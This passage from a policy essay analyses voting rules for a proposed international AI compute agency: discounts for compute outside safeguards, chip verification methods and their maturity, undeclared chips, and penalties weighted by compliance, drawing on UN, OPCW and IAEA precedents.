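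Such an agency could combine the discount with a freeze. It would fix B's maximum at 25 votes, based on B's compute at a past date, and reduce that number according to the share of B's current compute that was closed. Once B had opened all its compute, adding chips would bring no more votes. But a member with closed chips could still gain votes by building open ones, which would lower its closed share, and rising states would dislike the fixed maximum as much as any other freeze.

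### What safeguards would have to show

To count a chip as safeguarded, the agency would need to know its location and owner, confirm both by inspection, measure the large training runs the chip takes part in, and have proof of how it is set up. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 technical checks and controls by how close they are to use and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature.

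| Check | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Feasible soon, but no international register exists |
| Timed signals to confirm location | Prototypes and early commercial tools |
| Inspection on site | Usable now, but needs many inspectors |
| Tamper-resistant metering of training runs | Missing |
| Attested chip settings | Commercial versions exist, but none that could withstand a hostile state |

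A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. But CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) concludes that such a system would need physical inspections to follow up leads, would cost a "non-trivial" amount, and has significant shortcomings that policymakers have mostly overlooked.

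Companies have begun to use location checks. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, or about half of one percent of the world total, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts at 20.2 million. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This requirement is much like the discount rule, since both offer status in return for openness.

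No law requires these checks yet. The US Chip Security Act would, but it was still a bill in November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". One of the bill's sponsors says Nvidia staff privately admitted they could meet them, and the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips.

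Ansari finds no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres. Inspectors can count the chips and compare them with the register, but they can learn little from a visit about what the chips did last month. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check this past use. A device on the data centre's outside connection would record a time-stamped, coded fingerprint of all traffic in and out. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. The method could expose undeclared work, but inspectors would still have to judge whether the declared work was allowed.

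**Metering.** Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. For now, an agency could infer what a cluster is doing from its power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training this way with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to hide their activity.

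**Attested settings.** An attested chip sends a signed report of the software and rules it is running. The H100 can do this with a secret key that Nvidia builds in at the factory, but the feature is meant to protect cloud customers from each other, not to stop a government from tampering with its own chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each of Aarne and Petrie's rule-enforcing chips in an enclosure, where the chip's added processor could monitor everything going in and out. If anyone broke the seal, the device would erase its key. A group of such chips could prove that a model's training stayed below a compute limit without revealing the exact amount used. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

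An agency founded today could therefore require members to declare their chips, confirm where the chips are and admit inspectors, but it could not yet require secure metering or attestation that a hostile owner could not defeat.

### Chips that nobody has declared

All these checks apply to chips the agency already knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding the others is the part of verification most likely to fail. Using Epoch AI's records, they traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company, and they estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

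Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is large. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one trial, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying to hide a site could perhaps conceal more than 10,000 chips.

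Owners of smuggled chips have an additional reason not to declare them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's compute. Giving China votes for these chips would reward it for evading American export controls, but refusing would leave it with less reason to reveal them. To find out where the chips are, the agency would probably have to offer an amnesty, which the United States would probably oppose.

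### Who classifies compute, and what states risk by opening it

A decision about whether chips are safeguarded could change a member's share of the votes more than years of building compute. In the example, if the agency ruled that C's chips were too old to meet a new standard, they would count as 2.5 votes instead of 10, and C's share would drop from 17% to 4.9%. If members made such rulings by a two-thirds vote, A and any one partner could impose this on C. The IAEA's Board named Egypt more advanced than South Africa for political reasons, and an AI agency's members would have an even clearer motive to distort the facts.

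Inspectors should therefore classify chips under rules that members agree on in advance, with some right of appeal. Members would still disagree about what the rules should be. Requiring attested settings would favour states with the newest chips, and it might give the American company that makes the chips and their keys a say in whether a Chinese data centre counted. Chinese officials are already suspicious of such features. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that they summoned Nvidia's representatives over American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Petrie and colleagues would publish their whole design and let every government involved monitor the supply chain. This might reassure a rival but would take years to arrange.

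States would also risk exposing secrets. Inspectors with access to the chips might learn how a company trains its models or obtain the models, and a list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first, and accept that this could leak sensitive information.

Inspection can be difficult even when a company invites it. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, unusually broad access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". American and Chinese companies would have far more to fear from inspectors who might report to the other country's government.

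A state can't take back a secret once inspectors have seen it, but members could change *d* the following year. A cautious government would therefore open its least sensitive data centres first and wait to see whether the agency kept its commitments.

### Choosing the discount

The lower *d* is, the more a member gains by opening its chips. The table shows B's share for different values of *d*.

| *d* | B does nothing | B opens its 25 units | B builds 25 more closed units |
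|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 35.7% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 32.3% | 19.2% |
| 0.5 | 17.2% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| 0.75 | 21.7% | 27.0% | 35.7% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 40% |

If closed compute is weighted at 0.5, B gets the same share by doubling its closed stock as by opening it. Above 0.5, doubling the closed stock gets B a larger share than opening it. An agency that wanted openness would therefore need a weight well below 0.5. At 0.25, B would have to quadruple its closed stock to match the votes it could get by opening what it has, which would take 75 more units and cost more than $1.1 trillion.

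Giving unsafeguarded compute zero weight is the simplest choice, because the agency would never have to count chips it can't inspect. But B would start with no votes. A would have 30 of the remaining 45 votes, exactly two thirds, and could pass every decision alone even though half of its chips were closed. B would be foolish to join on those terms unless it was ready to open its data centres to inspection on the first day.

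Military compute is the hardest case for a rule that gives no votes to compute outside safeguards. No government would let foreign inspectors into a data centre that its armed forces use for targeting or code-breaking, so these chips could never earn votes. Arguably they shouldn't, since other states have most reason to fear them. But the agency also most needs states with large armed forces as members. If half of A's compute were military, A might accept a quarter of a vote for each of those units more readily than none.

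With any value above zero, the agency has to give votes for chips it has agreed not to inspect. It could take the member's word for how many there are, which would invite exaggeration, or count them only up to the number that satellite images and sales records support. Governments could also call a civilian cluster military to keep inspectors out, though at a value of 0.25 they would lose three quarters of the cluster's votes. Petrie and colleagues' chips might eventually help with the reverse worry by proving that a civilian model runs only in known civilian data centres.

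A value of around 0.25 seems a reasonable compromise because it leaves B enough votes to make joining worthwhile and still makes placing chips under safeguards much more attractive than hoarding them. The number has no deeper justification, and members would bargain over it as IMF members do over their quota formula.

### When the same result takes fewer chips

Compute may be losing its value as a measure of what a state's AI can do, because algorithms keep improving. Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that these improvements account for most of the recent growth in capability.

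Estimates of the speed vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a factor of about six for modern models, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds factors from two to 400, with a median of about ten, but warns that the method is unreliable. For running models rather than training them, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a factor of 3.2 a year for the part of the fall in prices that comes from algorithms. Most of the central estimates are between three and ten.

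Progress that all members share would not distort the votes, because votes depend only on each member's share of compute. If all four members could do six times as much with each chip, A would still have 60% of their total capability. But the votes would be distorted if some members were ahead of others. If progress is sixfold a year, a country whose developers are a year behind needs six chips to do what the leader does with one. If B were a year behind A, its 25 units would be worth about four of A's, and its votes would greatly overstate its capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also finds that some improvements work better at large scale, so the biggest owners of compute may gain more from them.

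Compute still determines how much a state can do with the models it has. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies. A state's share of compute therefore remains a fair rough measure for an agency concerned with how much AI a state can put to work.

The agency could look for a better measure than compute. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies pace their work by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. They would stop at agreed levels until they could understand and monitor their models better. Loss might be a good way to set limits, though Kaplan sees drawbacks even there, but it would be a bad basis for votes. An agency that gave more votes for a lower loss would be rewarding capability, and it would need access to internal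 data from every company to count the votes.

Better algorithms undermine the safeguards more than the vote count. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would perform that many in about 16 weeks at full theoretical speed, or about nine months at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A cluster of this size, which is near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, could therefore train a model on the scale of some of today's leading ones. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply points out that the strongest Claude models may have used more.

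If the requirement falls by a factor of six a year, the same job would take about 1,700 chips after one year and 280 after two. Even at a factor of three, it would take only 1,100 after two years. The agency would have to apply its safeguards to ever smaller clusters, at growing cost. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. That would slow the decline, but compliance would be much harder to verify than a count of chips.

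Discounting votes would do almost nothing to make members disclose these small clusters. Ten thousand chips are about 0.05% of the 20.2 million in the world. Even if *d* were zero, a member that hid them would lose only about 0.05 percentage points of the vote, worth about $50 million if control of the agency were worth $100 billion. The chips alone would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, and losing those votes would hardly deter a government willing to pay that for a secret project. The discount could persuade states to put the large data centres that hold most of the world's compute under safeguards, but the agency would have to rely on inspectors, informants and intelligence to find a secret laboratory.

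## Weighting votes by verified compliance

An agency could instead tie each member's votes to its verified compliance with the rules, as confirmed by inspectors or agreed technical checks. A member could then lose half its votes for running one secret laboratory, however few chips the laboratory held.

The simplest way to weight votes by verified compliance is to make compliance a condition of voting, so that a member has either all its votes or none. Forethought's joint project includes a mild version of this, reserving votes for countries that agree to stop training frontier models. The agency could also multiply each member's votes by a compliance score, or award extra votes for restraint, such as letting inspectors seal chips that a member has switched off.

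### A score that multiplies a fixed weight

Suppose the four members keep weights of 60, 25, 10 and 5 whatever they build, and inspectors score each member's compliance from 0 to 1. A member with weight *w* and score *k* casts *wk* votes. If everyone scores 0.8, the members cast a total of 80 votes and their shares equal their weights. If B then improves to 1.0, it casts 25 votes out of 85, and its share rises from 25% to 29.4% without adding any compute.

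| Member | All score 0.8 | B rises to 1.0 | A falls to 0.6, others stay at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 56.5% | 52.9% |
| B | 25% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| C | 10% | 9.4% | 11.8% |
| D | 5% | 4.7% | 5.9% |

B's improvement also gives B more voting power. If decisions need two thirds of the votes, A and C can at first pass them with their combined 70%. After B improves, A and C have only 65.9%, so A needs either B or both C and D.

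Large members gain the most from a better score. Another 0.1 would add 2.8 percentage points to A's share of the vote, 2.3 to B's, 1.1 to C's and only 0.6 to D's. An agency would want A to have the strongest incentive, because A has the most chips to misuse, but D would have little reason to accept expensive inspections to gain votes.

The weights have to stay fixed for this to work. If the agency multiplied each member's current compute by its score, B could reach 40% of the vote by doubling its compute, gaining much more than it would from perfect compliance. The agency could use frozen shares of compute as the weights, but rising states would object, as they would to any freeze. Equal weights would avoid that objection but would probably keep A from joining.

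### Unpaid dues at the United Nations

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its unpaid dues equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years. This requires no vote, and a UN spokesperson said in January 2026 that it is "not a decision of the Secretary-General" (China Daily, 2026). The Assembly decides only whether to exempt a member that cannot pay for reasons beyond its control.

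Small debtors do lose their votes. Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026) covers the latest group. The penalty has not reliably made Venezuela pay. It had also lost its vote in 2022, when it needed to pay about $40 million to recover it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Loses Vote at UN over Unpaid Dues*. Iran lost its vote in 2021 and 2022. The first time, it said American sanctions prevented it from paying even the minimum, and it won an exemption after months of negotiation.

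The Assembly was much gentler with the Soviet Union and France, which refused to pay for peacekeeping forces in the Middle East and the Congo. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that members had to share these costs, and the Assembly accepted its opinion, but attempts to collect the money largely failed. The Soviet government argued that a debtor did not lose its vote automatically and that the Assembly had to decide, according to *Analysis of Article 19 of U.N. Charter*.

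The Assembly never decided. *Consensus and Authority Behind United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* (1967) describes how the United States pressed for the penalty at the virtually deadlocked session of 1964–65 and then gave up. UN records show that members avoided a confrontation by taking up only matters nobody objected to. They later agreed by consensus not to apply Article 19 to the disputed operations.

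More recently, the United States has come close to losing its vote. Chen (2025), in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, estimated that its debt to the UN could pass $5.3 billion in 2026, enough for it to lose its vote in 2027 unless it paid around $1 billion. Chen expected it to lose the vote by 2028, but noted that it would keep its Security Council veto. In September 2026 the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026) reports that the payment secured its vote, though it still owed $1.312 billion to the regular budget.

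The threat of losing its vote may have led the United States to pay some of what it owed, although an American official had also made payment conditional on UN reforms. The United States still did not pay everything. A country that owes slightly less than two years' dues has the same vote as one that owes nothing, so a government that cares only about its vote will pay just enough to keep it. Members of an AI agency would have the same reason to do the minimum if compliance were simply a condition of voting.

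### Syria's suspension from the chemical weapons body

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has suspended Syria for breaking its central rule. In April 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, declare any other chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of these things, according to OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021).

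On 21 April 2021 the conference of all members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office, the first such suspension in the organisation's history. Quinn and Masterson (2021), in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, report that 87 states voted in favour, 15 voted against and 34 abstained. The decision needed two thirds of the votes, and it would have fallen just short if abstentions had counted as votes.

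By then four years had passed since the attacks, and the penalty had little effect. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it "largely symbolic". Syria's government kept obstructing inspectors until rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* describes how the new government then opened sites and records, and in June 2026 added facilities, munitions and storage sites to the old declaration. The council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026.

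The 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure before regaining its vote, and 19 of 26 issues were still open when it did. Members had bypassed that requirement in November 2025 by letting the council consider "any progress made", while insisting in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that they were setting no precedent. With a graded score, they could have returned part of Syria's vote as each issue closed, without making an exception to their own rule.

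### The nuclear agency's suspension clause

The IAEA Statute has almost the same rule on unpaid dues as the UN Charter. It also lets the General Conference suspend a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or its agreements with the agency. Each state has one vote, and suspension requires two thirds of those present and voting.

In 1982 some members tried to suspend Israel, which had bombed an Iraqi reactor the year before, but they fell short of the required two-thirds majority. The conference then voted 41 to 39 to reject the Israeli delegates' credentials, a step that needed only a simple majority. The American delegation walked out, and the United States resumed its participation only in 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

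The Board has also punished a member without changing its voting rights. In June 1994 it cut most technical aid to North Korea for obstructing inspectors, and North Korea left the agency within days.

### When the voters are also the judges

B gains exactly as much when A's score falls to 0.6 as when its own rises to 1.0. B might find it easier to persuade C and D to find fault with A than to open its laboratories or give up a forbidden project. Members would then use compliance findings against their rivals.

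Opponents of Syria's suspension made this accusation. Russia called the OPCW a political tool, and Syria's delegate dismissed the charges as fabricated. The new government's disclosures later confirmed the inspectors' finding that Syria's declaration was incomplete, so a charge of politics does not show that a finding is wrong. But the 1982 vote on Israel's credentials and the choice of Egypt over South Africa show that members sometimes bend the rules to punish a country.

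Weighted votes would make the problem worse. If members set the scores by a two-thirds majority, A could block any finding against itself. If the accused member could not vote, B would have 62.5% of the remaining votes in a case against A, its main rival, and would need only one other member's support to reach a finding against it.

It would be better for inspectors to set the scores and for members to overturn one only by a large majority. Members should also have a right of appeal to independent judges. The World Trade Organization makes rulings even harder to overturn, since a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Even so, the United States has kept the organisation's appeals body from working since 2019 by blocking the appointment of new judges. A powerful member of an AI agency could do the same if appointing judges required its consent.

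The agency could also reduce B's gain from A's punishment by treating lost votes as abstentions that still count towards the total. B's share would then stay at 25% when A's score fell. But each penalty would make decisions harder to pass, and a few serious violations could paralyse the agency.

### How heavy a penalty can be

A penalty has to be heavy enough to deter cheating but light enough that a punished member stays. Let *M* be the value of membership to a state that obeys the rules, minus the burden of obeying them. Let *L* be the value of the votes it would lose as a penalty, and *G* what it would gain by cheating. The agency catches a cheat with probability *q* and wrongly penalises an honest member with probability *r*.

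An honest member can expect *M* − *rL*, and a cheat can expect *M* + *G* − *qL*. Honesty therefore pays better if (*q* − *r*)*L* is greater than *G*. A punished member will stay only if *L* is less than *M*, so a penalty that does both jobs must satisfy

*G*/(*q* − *r*) < *L* < *M*

Suppose control of the agency is worth $100 billion to B, so its 25% share of the votes is worth $25 billion. Obeying the rules costs B $10 billion more than the other benefits of membership are worth, so *M* is $15 billion. B would gain $4.5 billion by cheating, and the chance of a wrongful penalty is 5%.

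| Chance of catching a cheat | Smallest penalty that deters B | Would B stay after that penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $6 billion | Yes |
| 50% | $10 billion | Yes |
| 30% | $18 billion | No |

With a 50% chance of detection, the agency needs a penalty between $10 billion and $15 billion. Suspending B's vote would cost B $25 billion, and B would leave. Cutting B's score from 0.8 to 0.3 would reduce its share of the vote to 11.1%, a loss of about $13.9 billion. That is enough to deter B but still leaves it better off staying in the agency. If the agency could only suspend members entirely, it would have to either ignore B's violation or lose B as a member.

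With a 30% chance of detection, no penalty both deters B and keeps it in the agency. A harsher penalty would not change this, because B can limit its loss to $15 billion by leaving. Better inspection would help, because it would lower the penalty needed for deterrence without giving honest members a reason to leave.

States with good alternatives outside the agency have a low *M*, and these are often the states an agency needs most. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe took away the Russian delegation's votes in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia stopped attending, and in 2017 it stopped paying its dues. The assembly gave the votes back in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea.

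Scher and colleagues would use economic sanctions and export controls on chips to penalize countries that stay outside their agreement, and would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure. These measures might keep B in. They would affect the United States much less, because its companies design most of the chips, so an agency could impose only a small penalty on its most important member.

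### What inspectors miss and what scores reward

*Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that Syria declared 26 chemical weapons locations in 2013 and that the OPCW came to believe there were about 100 more. Inspectors found hidden materials and munitions only after a new government let them in. Inspectors would have the same difficulty finding hidden chips, and a score based on finding no violations would favour the members that hid them best.

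A better score would measure how much inspectors could check. A member that turned them away would lose votes without anyone having to prove what it was hiding. The council handled Syria's missed deadline in roughly this way, because it did not have to find the undeclared weapons to establish that Syria had not declared them.

The score should also not deter members from admitting violations. If B loses votes for revealing a secret data centre, it has a reason to keep the site secret. The OPCW restored Syria's rights less than a month after Syria admitted how much the old declaration had left out. An AI agency could let a member keep its score if it discloses a violation before inspectors find it, and then corrects it.

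Members would still try to raise their scores by the easiest means, and paperwork is easier than giving up a valuable training run. Suppose the agency rates B 1.0 for its chip register, 1.0 for admitting inspectors and 0.2 for obeying the training limit. If it averages the ratings, B scores 0.73 and has 23.4% of the votes, hardly less than the 25% it would have with a score of 0.8. If it multiplies them, B scores 0.2 and has 7.7%, so high ratings elsewhere can't make up for a serious violation.

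Governments can prepare for a known checklist. Inspectors could vary what they check and arrive without notice, but less predictable scores would be easier to attack as biased. A published method with some random inspections is probably the best compromise, though a determined government would still learn to pass the published part.

### Votes for chips under seal

The agency could give a member one extra vote for each unit of compute the member switches off and seals. Inspectors could check this more easily than almost any other promise, because a switched-off data centre draws very little power and they can watch its doors with cameras. They would not have to learn what the chips had been doing.

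The agency would mostly be rewarding members for sealing chips that nobody wanted to use. If B sealed five units, it would have 30 votes out of 105, or 28.6%. The gain is worth about $0.7 billion per unit sealed. But a unit of compute is about three 100-megawatt data centres, which could earn about $7 billion a year on the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. B would therefore keep its busy data centres running and seal the ones that were obsolete or had no customers.

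The credit could even encourage members to buy chips. C's next sealed unit would bring it votes worth about $0.9 billion, so C would profit from buying old chips and sealing them if a unit cost less than that, which is about 6% of the price of a new unit. The refrigerant makers did much the same when they produced waste gas to destroy it. Reverse grandfathering avoids this problem because it takes votes away for owning compute instead of adding them for leaving it idle.

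The agency could count only chips that were in regular use before a past date, and give them less credit as they aged. But it would need records of past use, and members that expected such a rule might run pointless jobs to make idle chips look busy.

Sealed chips also remain available to a government that decides to break the agreement. Inspectors would notice a broken seal quickly, but a large cluster could exceed Scher and colleagues' training limit within hours or days. Granting votes for destroying chips instead of sealing them would remove this danger, but the chips could then never be used for something harmless.

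If members' basic weights are fixed, members lose no votes by shutting down chips, so restraint credits would add little except opportunities for abuse. The credits might be worth having as part of a particular deal in which members agreed to seal named data centres known to be busy.

### Which form best reverses the incentive

A graded score on fixed weights is the best of these rules, because a member that builds too much compute can lose votes. Suppose the agency caps B at 25 units and B builds 2.5 more. Under compute-weighted voting, B's share would rise from 25% to 26.8%. If the agency instead cut B's score from 0.8 to 0.6 for breaking the cap, B's share would fall to 20%.

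The penalty would still be small compared with the profits. Five percentage points are worth $5 billion to B, or $2 billion for each extra unit. That acts like a 13% surcharge on the $15 billion price of a unit. At today's margins, many data centres would be worth building anyway. To enforce a cap, the agency would need other penalties, such as cutting off the supply of chips.

A strict condition is more useful when a state joins than afterwards. The agency could withhold votes from a new member until it had filed a chip register and admitted inspectors. The new member would have no votes to lose, so the condition would not punish it as a later suspension would. Once it had joined, graded penalties would be less likely than full suspension to drive it out.

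The agency could soon score members on whether they admit inspectors and keep their declared chips under a cap. But it would need secure metering to score reliably whether they obey a limit on training runs. Until such metering exists, a member might earn a high score only because it had disguised its training well.
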